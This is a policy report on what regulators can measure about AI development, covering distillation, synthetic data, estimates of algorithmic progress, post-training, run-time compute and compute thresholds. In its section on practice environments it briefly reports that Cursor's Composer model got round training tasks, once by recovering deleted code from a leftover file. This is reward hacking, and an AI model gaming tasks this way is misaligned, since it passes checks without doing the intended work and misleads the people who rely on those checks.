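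A supplier can watermark its model's answers by adding a statistical pattern to their wording. Testing a student model could then provide evidence that it was trained on those answers. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected such training with high confidence even when watermarked answers made up only 5% of the training text. This works only if the supplier added the watermark beforehand.

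Governments have since joined the dispute. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

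The technique is standard, and many developers use it on their own models. It is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing products. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether its use is permitted, which measuring the data cannot settle.

It is also unclear how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Measuring its effect would require comparing these models with versions trained without American models' answers, which no one outside the companies can do.

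### Data with no outside source

Developers also train on text from their own models, which is even harder for an outsider to trace because it involves no publisher, licence or competitor's log. To address this, the EU's template has developers name the models that generated the data, so that readers can look up the summaries for those models.

In practice, synthetic data can't be traced far through these summaries. OpenAI names GPT-5.6 as one source of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-5.6 comes in several versions. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* found a summary for the Luna version but none for Sol or Terra. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists only general kinds of source models, such as large language models, and adds that some of the data came from Anthropic models not on the market. Developers don't have to publish summaries for such models. The Commission requires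 a general description of the models' training data, but only if the developer knows what that data was and the description is needed to protect people's rights or prevent evasion.

Synthetic data also weakens membership tests. If one model rewrites a news article and a second model trains on the new version, the second model has never seen the original wording, so a test on the original may find nothing even though the model may have learned the article's facts and arguments. A developer ordered to destroy everything derived from a dataset would also need to know which of its synthetic texts drew on that dataset, possibly through several generations of models.

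Synthetic data makes even the token count less informative, because the amount of data then depends partly on how much text a developer's chips can generate. Erben and colleagues name synthetic data as one reason pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. A developer can use one model to improve the data for the next, and the benefit won't show up in the size of the next pre-training run.

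## Algorithmic insight: estimated after the fact

An idea for training models more efficiently has no weight, price or location, so outsiders measure algorithmic insight by its effect, usually the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital can't explain. In AI, analysts treat the improvement that extra training compute can't explain as algorithmic progress, so their estimate also includes the errors in everything they did measure.

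### Effective compute

Suppose a new method lets a developer use 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a level of performance that used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The method's compute-equivalent gain is 3, because the old method needs three times the compute to reach the same performance. Effective compute is the compute actually used multiplied by this gain, so the run's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The gain is defined only relative to an older method, and analysts have to estimate it from models that already exist.

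The usual starting point is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training text and loss on standard collections of text. They began with a known scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. A bigger model or more training text makes one of the fractions smaller.

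To include progress over time, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a constant percentage each year. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2015 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the formula attributes the difference to that growth. Because the parameter method multiplies N by D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight months.

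The estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a reduction by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which later work usually rounds to 3.

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Anson Ho concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with updated data also gave a much wider confidence interval, from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

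### Faster estimates from newer models

Old language tests are of little use for comparing recent models, because good models all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this problem by combining the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. To estimate how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

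The weak point is the comparison of Meta's models, which covered only 12 models in three families. Results from two families imply that compute requirements fall four- or fivefold a year, but those from the third, Llama 3.1, imply a twentyfold fall. The Llama 3.1 models improved less with extra compute, so the method attributes more of everyone's progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues doubted this result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range of estimates is 1 to 50 times a year.

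Aaron Scher used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher tracked how the smallest amount of training compute that had reached a given test score fell over time among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across score levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The results vary widely between score levels. At a score of 45, the required compute fell 30,000-fold per year, but at 50 it fell only about twofold.

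A critic in the comments suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models did not drive the result, but pointed out that this was still a large change from so few data points. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

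### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly later developers can match an existing model with less compute. Unlike the first developer, they know that the result is possible and can train on the earlier model's answers, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded models that they knew to be distilled, because leaving out the teacher model's compute makes the student model look more efficient than it is. Scher included them because later developers will normally have older models to learn from.

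Even similar estimates can describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 estimate of pre-training efficiency, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a fourfold gain per year, and an estimate based on the price of running models. A method that makes training cheaper doesn't necessarily make a model cheaper to run, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

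Compute and algorithms also improved at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some gains credited to software may have been possible only because compute was growing. To test this, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each innovation saved.

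Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute, and the saving was about the same at every scale tested. The transformer was the exception. It needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to reach a fairly high loss, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of typical notable models in 2023 and estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. They estimate that a better balance between model size and training data gave another 3.7-fold. With the smaller innovations, their estimated total is 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold per year.

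If this is right, much of the progress that looks like a steady supply of new ideas came from using one old idea with more and more compute. The measured rate of progress then depends on the older model used as the baseline. In one example, the same series of modern models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with standard transformers. However, the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure depends on extending the trend far beyond that size.

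Better data explains another part. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these would give a 44-fold gain, but the newest text and recipe together gave only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Similarly, the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a 7.9-fold gain in combination, when multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7-fold. Analysts who multiply separate estimates are therefore likely to overstate progress.

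Patel and Han acknowledge that their models were too small to show many of the gains, and that careful text filtering may matter less for large models. Still, an outsider who estimates that a developer has become ten times more efficient can't tell whether the developer found a new algorithm or bought better data. Almost all the estimates also cover post-training poorly, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes.

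### How long a threshold keeps its meaning

The disagreement matters for any rule with a fixed training-compute threshold. The table shows how many years it would take for the compute needed to reach a given level of performance to fall tenfold, calculated as log 10 divided by the log of the annual rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small-scale experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 5.1 years |
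| Gundlach and colleagues | Known pre-training innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, judged by many tests | 6 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 times | 12 months |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60 times | Under 7 months |

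Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is the EU threshold. Two years later, a developer could train an equally capable model with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if requirements fall threefold a year, or with 2.8 × 10²¹ if they fall sixtyfold. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 could perform the second run in about 80 days. That seems implausible, which is a reason to doubt that the highest rate could last two years. But even at the lowest rate in the table, training such a model would by then take well under the threshold.

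Catch-up progress is more relevant for this purpose, because a regulator worried about a particular ability needs to know how cheaply anyone could reproduce it, whether through distillation or a new algorithm. Even Scher's critic thought three times a year was too low for catch-up. But Scher's figures include models that score well partly because they use more compute to answer each question, or because their developers trained them with the tests in mind. The rate for abilities that matter in practice probably lies between the extremes, but the evidence doesn't narrow it much further.

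A regulator could lower the threshold as efficiency improves. Barnett argues that governments would have to do this to keep restricting dangerous models, and would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Because the rate of improvement is so uncertain, they couldn't set a reliable timetable in advance. A threshold meant only to identify the developers with the largest runs would last longer, since the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, it would miss increasingly capable models trained with less compute.

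### Papers, patents, people and prices

Algorithmic insight sometimes leaves more direct traces. Papers are the most informative, because they describe the idea itself. Google published the transformer in 2017, and anyone could read how it worked. But companies can choose not to publish, and when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's architecture nor its training method. Published ideas also don't explain all past progress. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 estimate. Better data, errors in the extrapolation or little-known innovations could explain the gap.

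A paper also may not show how important an idea will become. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A reader who saw only the small experiment would have no reason to single out the algorithm.

Patents are slower, because patent offices normally publish an application about 18 months after filing. At the threefold annual rate, compute requirements would fall about fivefold in that time. A company that wants to keep a method secret also has good reason not to apply. Staff moves between companies are easier to see, often from researchers' public profiles. These moves may show where an idea could have spread, but not what the idea was or whether the new employer used it.

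Prices reflect efficiency gains even when the methods behind them are secret. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of this drop came from competition and cheaper hardware. The study looked only at open models to limit the effect of competition, divided by the fall in hardware prices, and estimated algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. Scher found that the median price per token fell 37-fold a year, but newer models often write far more tokens to answer the same question, so the price has to be measured for the whole task. Prices also provide little information about training, and a model that a company uses only internally has no price.

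### What rivals can reproduce

The best-known recent test of secrecy began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI described the approach in general terms but didn't publish the training method. On 20 January 2025, just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with similar results, and published its method. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

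A regulator that followed only the size of pre-training runs would have missed both the gain and its spread. The Epoch AI article suggests that rapid software progress makes DeepSeek's speed less surprising, especially if it relied heavily on distillation, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek worked out for itself. The four months are also counted from OpenAI's release rather than from its discovery of the method. Rivals can't try to match a result they don't know about, so a developer that keeps its best models for internal use could hide an advance for longer.

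Another approach is to look for developers whose models perform better than their compute would predict. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They related each model's score on a broad knowledge test to its training compute, release date and developer. They defined "secret sauce" as any advantage that a developer kept across its models after allowing for compute and date.

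Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute, and Microsoft about 60 times. But the study's definition of "secret sauce" includes good data and teacher models as well as algorithms, and its compute totals leave out the generation of synthetic data, which Microsoft's phi models relied on. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. An auditor therefore couldn't measure a company's efficiency on one model and assume that it applied to the next.

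Compute mattered much more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to it. This supports using compute to identify the leading developers, though the data end just as reasoning models were becoming common. Below the frontier, ideas and data matter more, and among major developers the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold during the period. These smaller models are the most likely to surprise a regulator, because it has less reason to watch their developers.

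### The compute that ideas need

Researchers need compute to test ideas, so watching compute might also reveal who is producing those ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute they need. Barnett traced the pre-training innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, back to the papers that introduced them. This gave 36 innovations, including network designs, ways of splitting text into tokens and methods for spreading a training run over many chips. Where a paper gave enough detail, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of its experiments and the combined speed of the chips used.

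Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute:

- If no project could use more FLOP than the training of GPT-2, a 2019 model, about half would have survived.
- If no project could use more computing capacity than eight H100s, about half would also have survived.
- A quarter used a negligible number of FLOP, mostly because they performed the same calculations more efficiently and needed only short tests. Some of these did need many chips. One method for sharing a model's memory across chips took hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

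These shares count every innovation equally, which may make the limits look more effective than they would have been. The transformer, which accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, was developed on a single machine with eight chips using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below both limits. One A100 at full speed could repeat the work in a day and a half. Researchers under a limit would also have tried to use their compute more carefully.

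Other weaknesses make the requirements look too low. The papers leave out most failed experiments, which can use a lot of compute. Olmo 3's experiments and failed runs took more chip-hours than its final models. Larger follow-up studies, which show whether an idea still works at scale, are often missing too. Barnett also couldn't include the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, or anything from post-training.

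With those limits in mind, the study suggests that monitoring large clusters is a poor way to detect new ideas. Eight H100s draw about 11 kW, roughly a thousandth of the 10 MW at which observers could find most sites. Tracking compute is more useful for seeing where someone applies an idea. If the largest gains appear only at scale, a developer has to run large experiments to confirm them and larger ones to benefit. An auditor could see both in the developer's job logs, though not necessarily what the developer had found.

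The link between compute and ideas may be getting stronger. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the FLOP per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware capacity about 2.1-fold, both faster than chips were getting cheaper. Barnett projects that if these trends continued to 2028, the typical innovation would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. The chips would draw about 1.4 MW, still too little to stand out in a satellite image, and the experiments for one innovation would together use a tenth of the EU's compute threshold for a single model.

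## Post-training tools and compute spent at run time

A developer can make a trained model more capable without repeating the main training run by training it further, connecting it to other software, or letting it use more compute on each question. Of these, only further training adds to the legal count of training compute, and it sometimes adds very little.

### Four ways to improve a trained model

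Reinforcement learning now relies heavily on practice environments, which simulate a program or workplace where the model can act. Barber and Denain, who consulted 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel. The model attempts a task many times, such as summarising revenue by region, and a grader, usually automated, scores each attempt. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, the scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from, so developers look for tasks that it solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

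Fine-tuning on examples of good work is simpler than reinforcement learning. It doesn't need a reliable grader, and one good example of a task can be enough. A founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer this method because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build.

Agent software lets a model do a job in many steps without changing the model's parameters. It passes the model's commands to tools such as a web browser, returns the results, and may store notes or divide the work among several copies of the model. Anthropic's Claude Code is agent software for programming.

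The last method is to spend more compute on each question. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can produce many answers and a program can pick the best. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that AlphaGo Zero had an estimated Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, but only 3,055 when it played without searching. Its training compute was the same in both cases.

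| Method | What it changes | Main records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in practice environments | The model's parameters | Job logs, tasks and scores, and contracts for bought environments | The developer, its cloud provider and the environment's seller |
| Fine-tuning on examples | The model's parameters | Job logs and the examples | Whoever does the fine-tuning, and any cloud provider |
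| Agent software | The tools and instructions around the model | Program code and logs of tool use | The company that sells the agent, or a user who wrote one |
| Longer or repeated thinking | The compute spent on each task | Token counts and bills | Whoever runs the model |

### What an improvement is worth in compute

Analysts compare these improvements, as they do algorithms, by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates this gain for a range of techniques, using published results instead of new experiments, so many of its figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had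 taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Run-time cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent program | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
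| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the gains were above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. But each gain applies only to the tasks tested, not to the model as a whole. InstructGPT, for example, was far better at following instructions than the model it came from, but no better at many other things.

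Suppose a post-training step adds 1% more compute to the earlier hypothetical run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brings a fivefold gain. On the tasks it helps with, the model performs like one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute count rises only to 2.424 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still 2.4 × 10²⁵ to the two significant digits that the European Commission asks for.

Reasoning models brought a broader gain than most of the 2023 techniques. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. Epoch used a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much, although o1 had probably taken less than 20% more than GPT-4o.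 Across several models and tests, Epoch's central estimate was a gain equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, with a range from 1 to 100 times.

The range is wide partly because Epoch had few data points and had to guess which models shared a base. Epoch also found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests it examined. For Anthropic's Claude models, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be the product of a roughly threefold gain from each. Only the reasoning training adds to a compute count.

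### Reinforcement learning's growing share

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Few developers have published the split since then. Some of the most recent figures come from Cursor, which makes programming tools and builds its Composer models on another developer's base model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) and The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* report Cursor's statements about two of these models.

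| Model | Date | Compute spent after the base model's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Late 2024 | Probably under 10% of the pre-training compute |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | January 2025 | About 20% |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | Reportedly about 100% |
| Cursor Composer 2 | March 2026 | About 300%, including further pre-training |
| Cursor Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Nearly 570%, including further pre-training, if the other 15% of the budget was the base |

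These figures come from different companies and don't all measure the same thing, but they suggest that post-training can no longer be treated as a small extra. The gains from this compute also varied. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, while Ord doubts that Grok 4 improved much from post-training, even though xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP on it. A regulator therefore couldn't correct a compute total by giving each FLOP of reinforcement learning a fixed extra weight.

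A training compute total can even rank models in the wrong order. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis that found GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training on a single base model, GPT-4o.

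Reinforcement learning becomes harder to miss as it grows, though. Once it takes as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the combined total by 5.5. It also takes more chip time per operation. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training. At the middle of those ranges, a reinforcement learning operation takes twice as much chip time as a pre-training one, so a developer that divided its FLOP equally between the two would spend two-thirds of its chip-hours on reinforcement learning.

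### Spending on practice environments

Environments also cost money, and purchases leave contracts and invoices. In September 2025, as Barber and Denain recount, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and projects that total spending by AI developers will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The figures may differ partly because Wing covers only sellers of coding and computer-use environments, while the $1 billion was a plan under discussion. Still, an outsider can't tell from them whether Anthropic spent $100 million or $1 billion.

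It is clearer that AI training is shifting toward reinforcement learning than how large the shift is. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, was working mostly on reinforcement learning by February 2026. *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* (Palazzolo) reports that Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells reinforcement learning environments, reached a valuation of $750 million.

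Barber and Denain found that a single reinforcement learning task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack around $300,000. They cite an estimate that training on one task takes about $2,400 of compute, more than the task itself usually costs. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion, so even $1 billion for environments would be small by comparison. An auditor looking for a growing reinforcement learning programme would probably learn more from how chips are used than from invoices for tasks and environments.

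The number of tasks is not a good measure either. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an AI agent deletes a feature from a program and the model has to rebuild it. Composer sometimes found workarounds, once by recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover file. Such a task can reward the model without teaching it the intended skill, so two developers with the same number of tasks could get very different results.

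Sellers of environments often don't know whether a customer uses them for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for fine-tuning, so they can't always help an auditor interpret their sales. Developers are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, so invoices will cover less of the work.

### When another company modifies the model

Attribution becomes harder when one company trains a model and another improves it. Under the AI Act, a model's provider has legal duties for it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the rule does not apply to the original developer.

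For the hypothetical model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 8 × 10²⁴. The 1% step described above takes 2.4 × 10²³, so another company could make the same fivefold improvement and remain far below the limit. A modifier often doesn't know the original total because the developer has kept it secret. If it can't estimate the total either, it uses as the limit a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model in the AI Act's higher-risk class and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The 1% step would be about a fourteenth of the higher-risk limit.

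The rule spares the many companies that make small adaptations, as the Commission intended. But it measures the effort put into a modification, not its effect. A separate limit on post-training would catch more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed a ban on post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. That would cover the 1% step, but not an improvement from agent software.

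Cursor's Composer 2 is an example of a modification that used well over one third of the original model's training compute. When Cursor launched it in March 2026, it didn't mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model whose weights anyone can download. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base. If so, Cursor's own training took about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, or about nine times the EU's one-third limit. The EU's rules for general-purpose models still may not apply, because the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a specialised model for software engineering.

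Moonshot knew how it had trained Kimi, and Cursor knew what it had added. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI's reinforcement learning platform under an authorised partnership. The public learned of the model's history because some users were observant, but an auditor with access to all three companies' records could have reconstructed it.

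### Run-time compute and training thresholds

Agent software and longer thinking pose a more basic problem for training-compute thresholds, because they can improve a model without adding to its training compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. With 10,000 times as much run-time compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. He bases this on earlier research suggesting that a tenfold increase in run-time compute improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the gains often level off after a few such increases.

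*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests this argument against published scores. On the same science test that Epoch used, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP scored 70% with 111,300 output tokens. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach that score, about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla gives this ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, which is more than these token counts imply. Scores levelled off in every period, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens.

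The two estimates of how many extra tokens are needed to make up for less training compute are closer than they look. Saving a factor of 1,000 in training compute, as in Ord's example, would take about 3,000 times as many tokens at the 14-fold rate and 16,000 times as many at the 25-fold rate. Ord's figure of 10,000 lies between them. The disagreement is over whether a small model can keep improving over that many tokens before its performance levels off. Ruiloba Portilla's data make continued improvement look unlikely, but they are sparse and leave out repeated sampling, where a program filters many answers. The work was also part of a fellowship at MIRI, whose proposed treaty depends on training thresholds.

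Another reply is that heavy run-time use also needs chips. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can produce only a hundredth as many answers. Companies that sell access to models already track usage, since they charge by the token. Token counts measure compute imperfectly, because large models use more operations per token than small ones, but the seller knows which model it ran.

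How much this reassures a regulator depends on the number of tasks. The hypothetical model has 200 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce. Suppose a million users each receive a million tokens a day. Serving them at 10% utilisation would take about 46,000 H100s drawing about 65 MW, which would be hard to overlook. But someone who wanted a billion tokens for one difficult problem would need only 46 of those chips for a day. At Composer 2.5's price of $2.50 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost $2,500. A person seeking help with a weapon might need to solve only a few such problems.

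Run-time computing is also easier than training to spread over many sites, so watching the largest data centres would reveal less of it. No seller counts the tokens when a user runs a downloaded model on private chips. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though the estimates vary widely. At that rate, the $2,500 problem would cost about $34 a year later. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that new and harder tasks remain expensive to run.

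Training compute is still useful for finding the leading developers. Ord and Epoch both expect the most capable models to remain among those trained with the most compute, and large models benefit from longer thinking too. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. Ord also considers a lower threshold for models post-trained for heavy run-time use, but notes that this would make the threshold less clear, and clarity is its main advantage.

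### Tests and the tools they depend on

The usual substitute for compute is a capability test, which measures the combined effect of training, tools and thinking time. A tester doesn't need to know how a developer achieved a result to see that a model can, for example, break into a computer system. But the score depends on what the tester lets the model use. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 scores much higher with tools than without them. A tester who switched off a model's longer thinking might miss about half of the gain from reasoning.

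Testers can't fix this by adding a standard allowance to every score. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. Extra thinking helped the larger model about five times as much as the smaller one on a test of scientific programming, but it helped the smaller model more on a test of customer-service tasks. A useful test report therefore has to give the tools, token budget and number of attempts along with the score. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take run-time compute into account.

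A careful test can become outdated if someone writes better agent software, even though the model hasn't changed. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, under which developers would introduce protections before a model reached the level they considered dangerous. Its size is hard to choose because the 2023 gains ranged from nothing to more than a thousandfold depending on the task, and a buffer large enough for the biggest gains would cover a great many harmless models.

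Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche take this as a reason to rely more on information gathered after a model's release. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), they argue that with agents much of the risk comes from how companies deploy a model, and that everyone from the model's developer to the company using the product should share information about incidents. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Incident reports can reveal what a test missed, but only after something has gone wrong.

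Testers need access to the product as well as the model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in a simulation of its own agent software, with matching tools. Someone who tested only Kimi K2.5, the model Composer 2.5 is built on, would miss most of the later training and the software that Cursor's customers use.

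## Researchers and the AI systems that now do research

Skilled people are the remaining input, and it is usually easy to tell whom they work for. Most researchers have one employer, named on their contracts, payslips and tax records. It is much harder to tell how much each researcher contributes to a model. Now that AI systems do part of the research, the number of employees is also a weaker guide to how fast a company can progress.

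### Four ways to count researchers

Outsiders count AI researchers mainly from papers, online profiles, visa records and company accounts. Author lists name people who worked on a particular model, and publication databases add their earlier employers and how often other researchers cite them. These two sources are useful only for companies that publish.

Profiles on professional networks such as LinkedIn also cover people who never publish, and they show when someone changes jobs. But people write their own profiles, and job titles can be vague. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, call many of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff".

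Visa records are more precise but cover fewer people. A US employer that wants to hire a foreign specialist on an H-1B visa has to declare the job title, workplace and wage, and the Department of Labor publishes this information. The records leave out citizens and permanent residents, and an application doesn't prove that anyone started work. Listed companies publish their total headcount, but Alphabet's figure doesn't show how many people at Google work on AI models.

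### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used author lists to study DeepSeek, the company behind the R1 reasoning model. The five main papers that DeepSeek had released since January 2024 named 223 authors. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, had profiles for 211 of them and past or present affiliations for 201. Zegart and Johnston used these affiliations to reconstruct each person's moves between institutions and countries.

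All but four of the 201 authors had at some point had a Chinese affiliation, and 111 had never had any other. Only 49 had ever had a US affiliation, 31 of them for just one year. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train leading AI researchers largely on its own, a conclusion that chip counts could not have supported. They also conclude that export controls and spending on compute can't by themselves protect the US lead.

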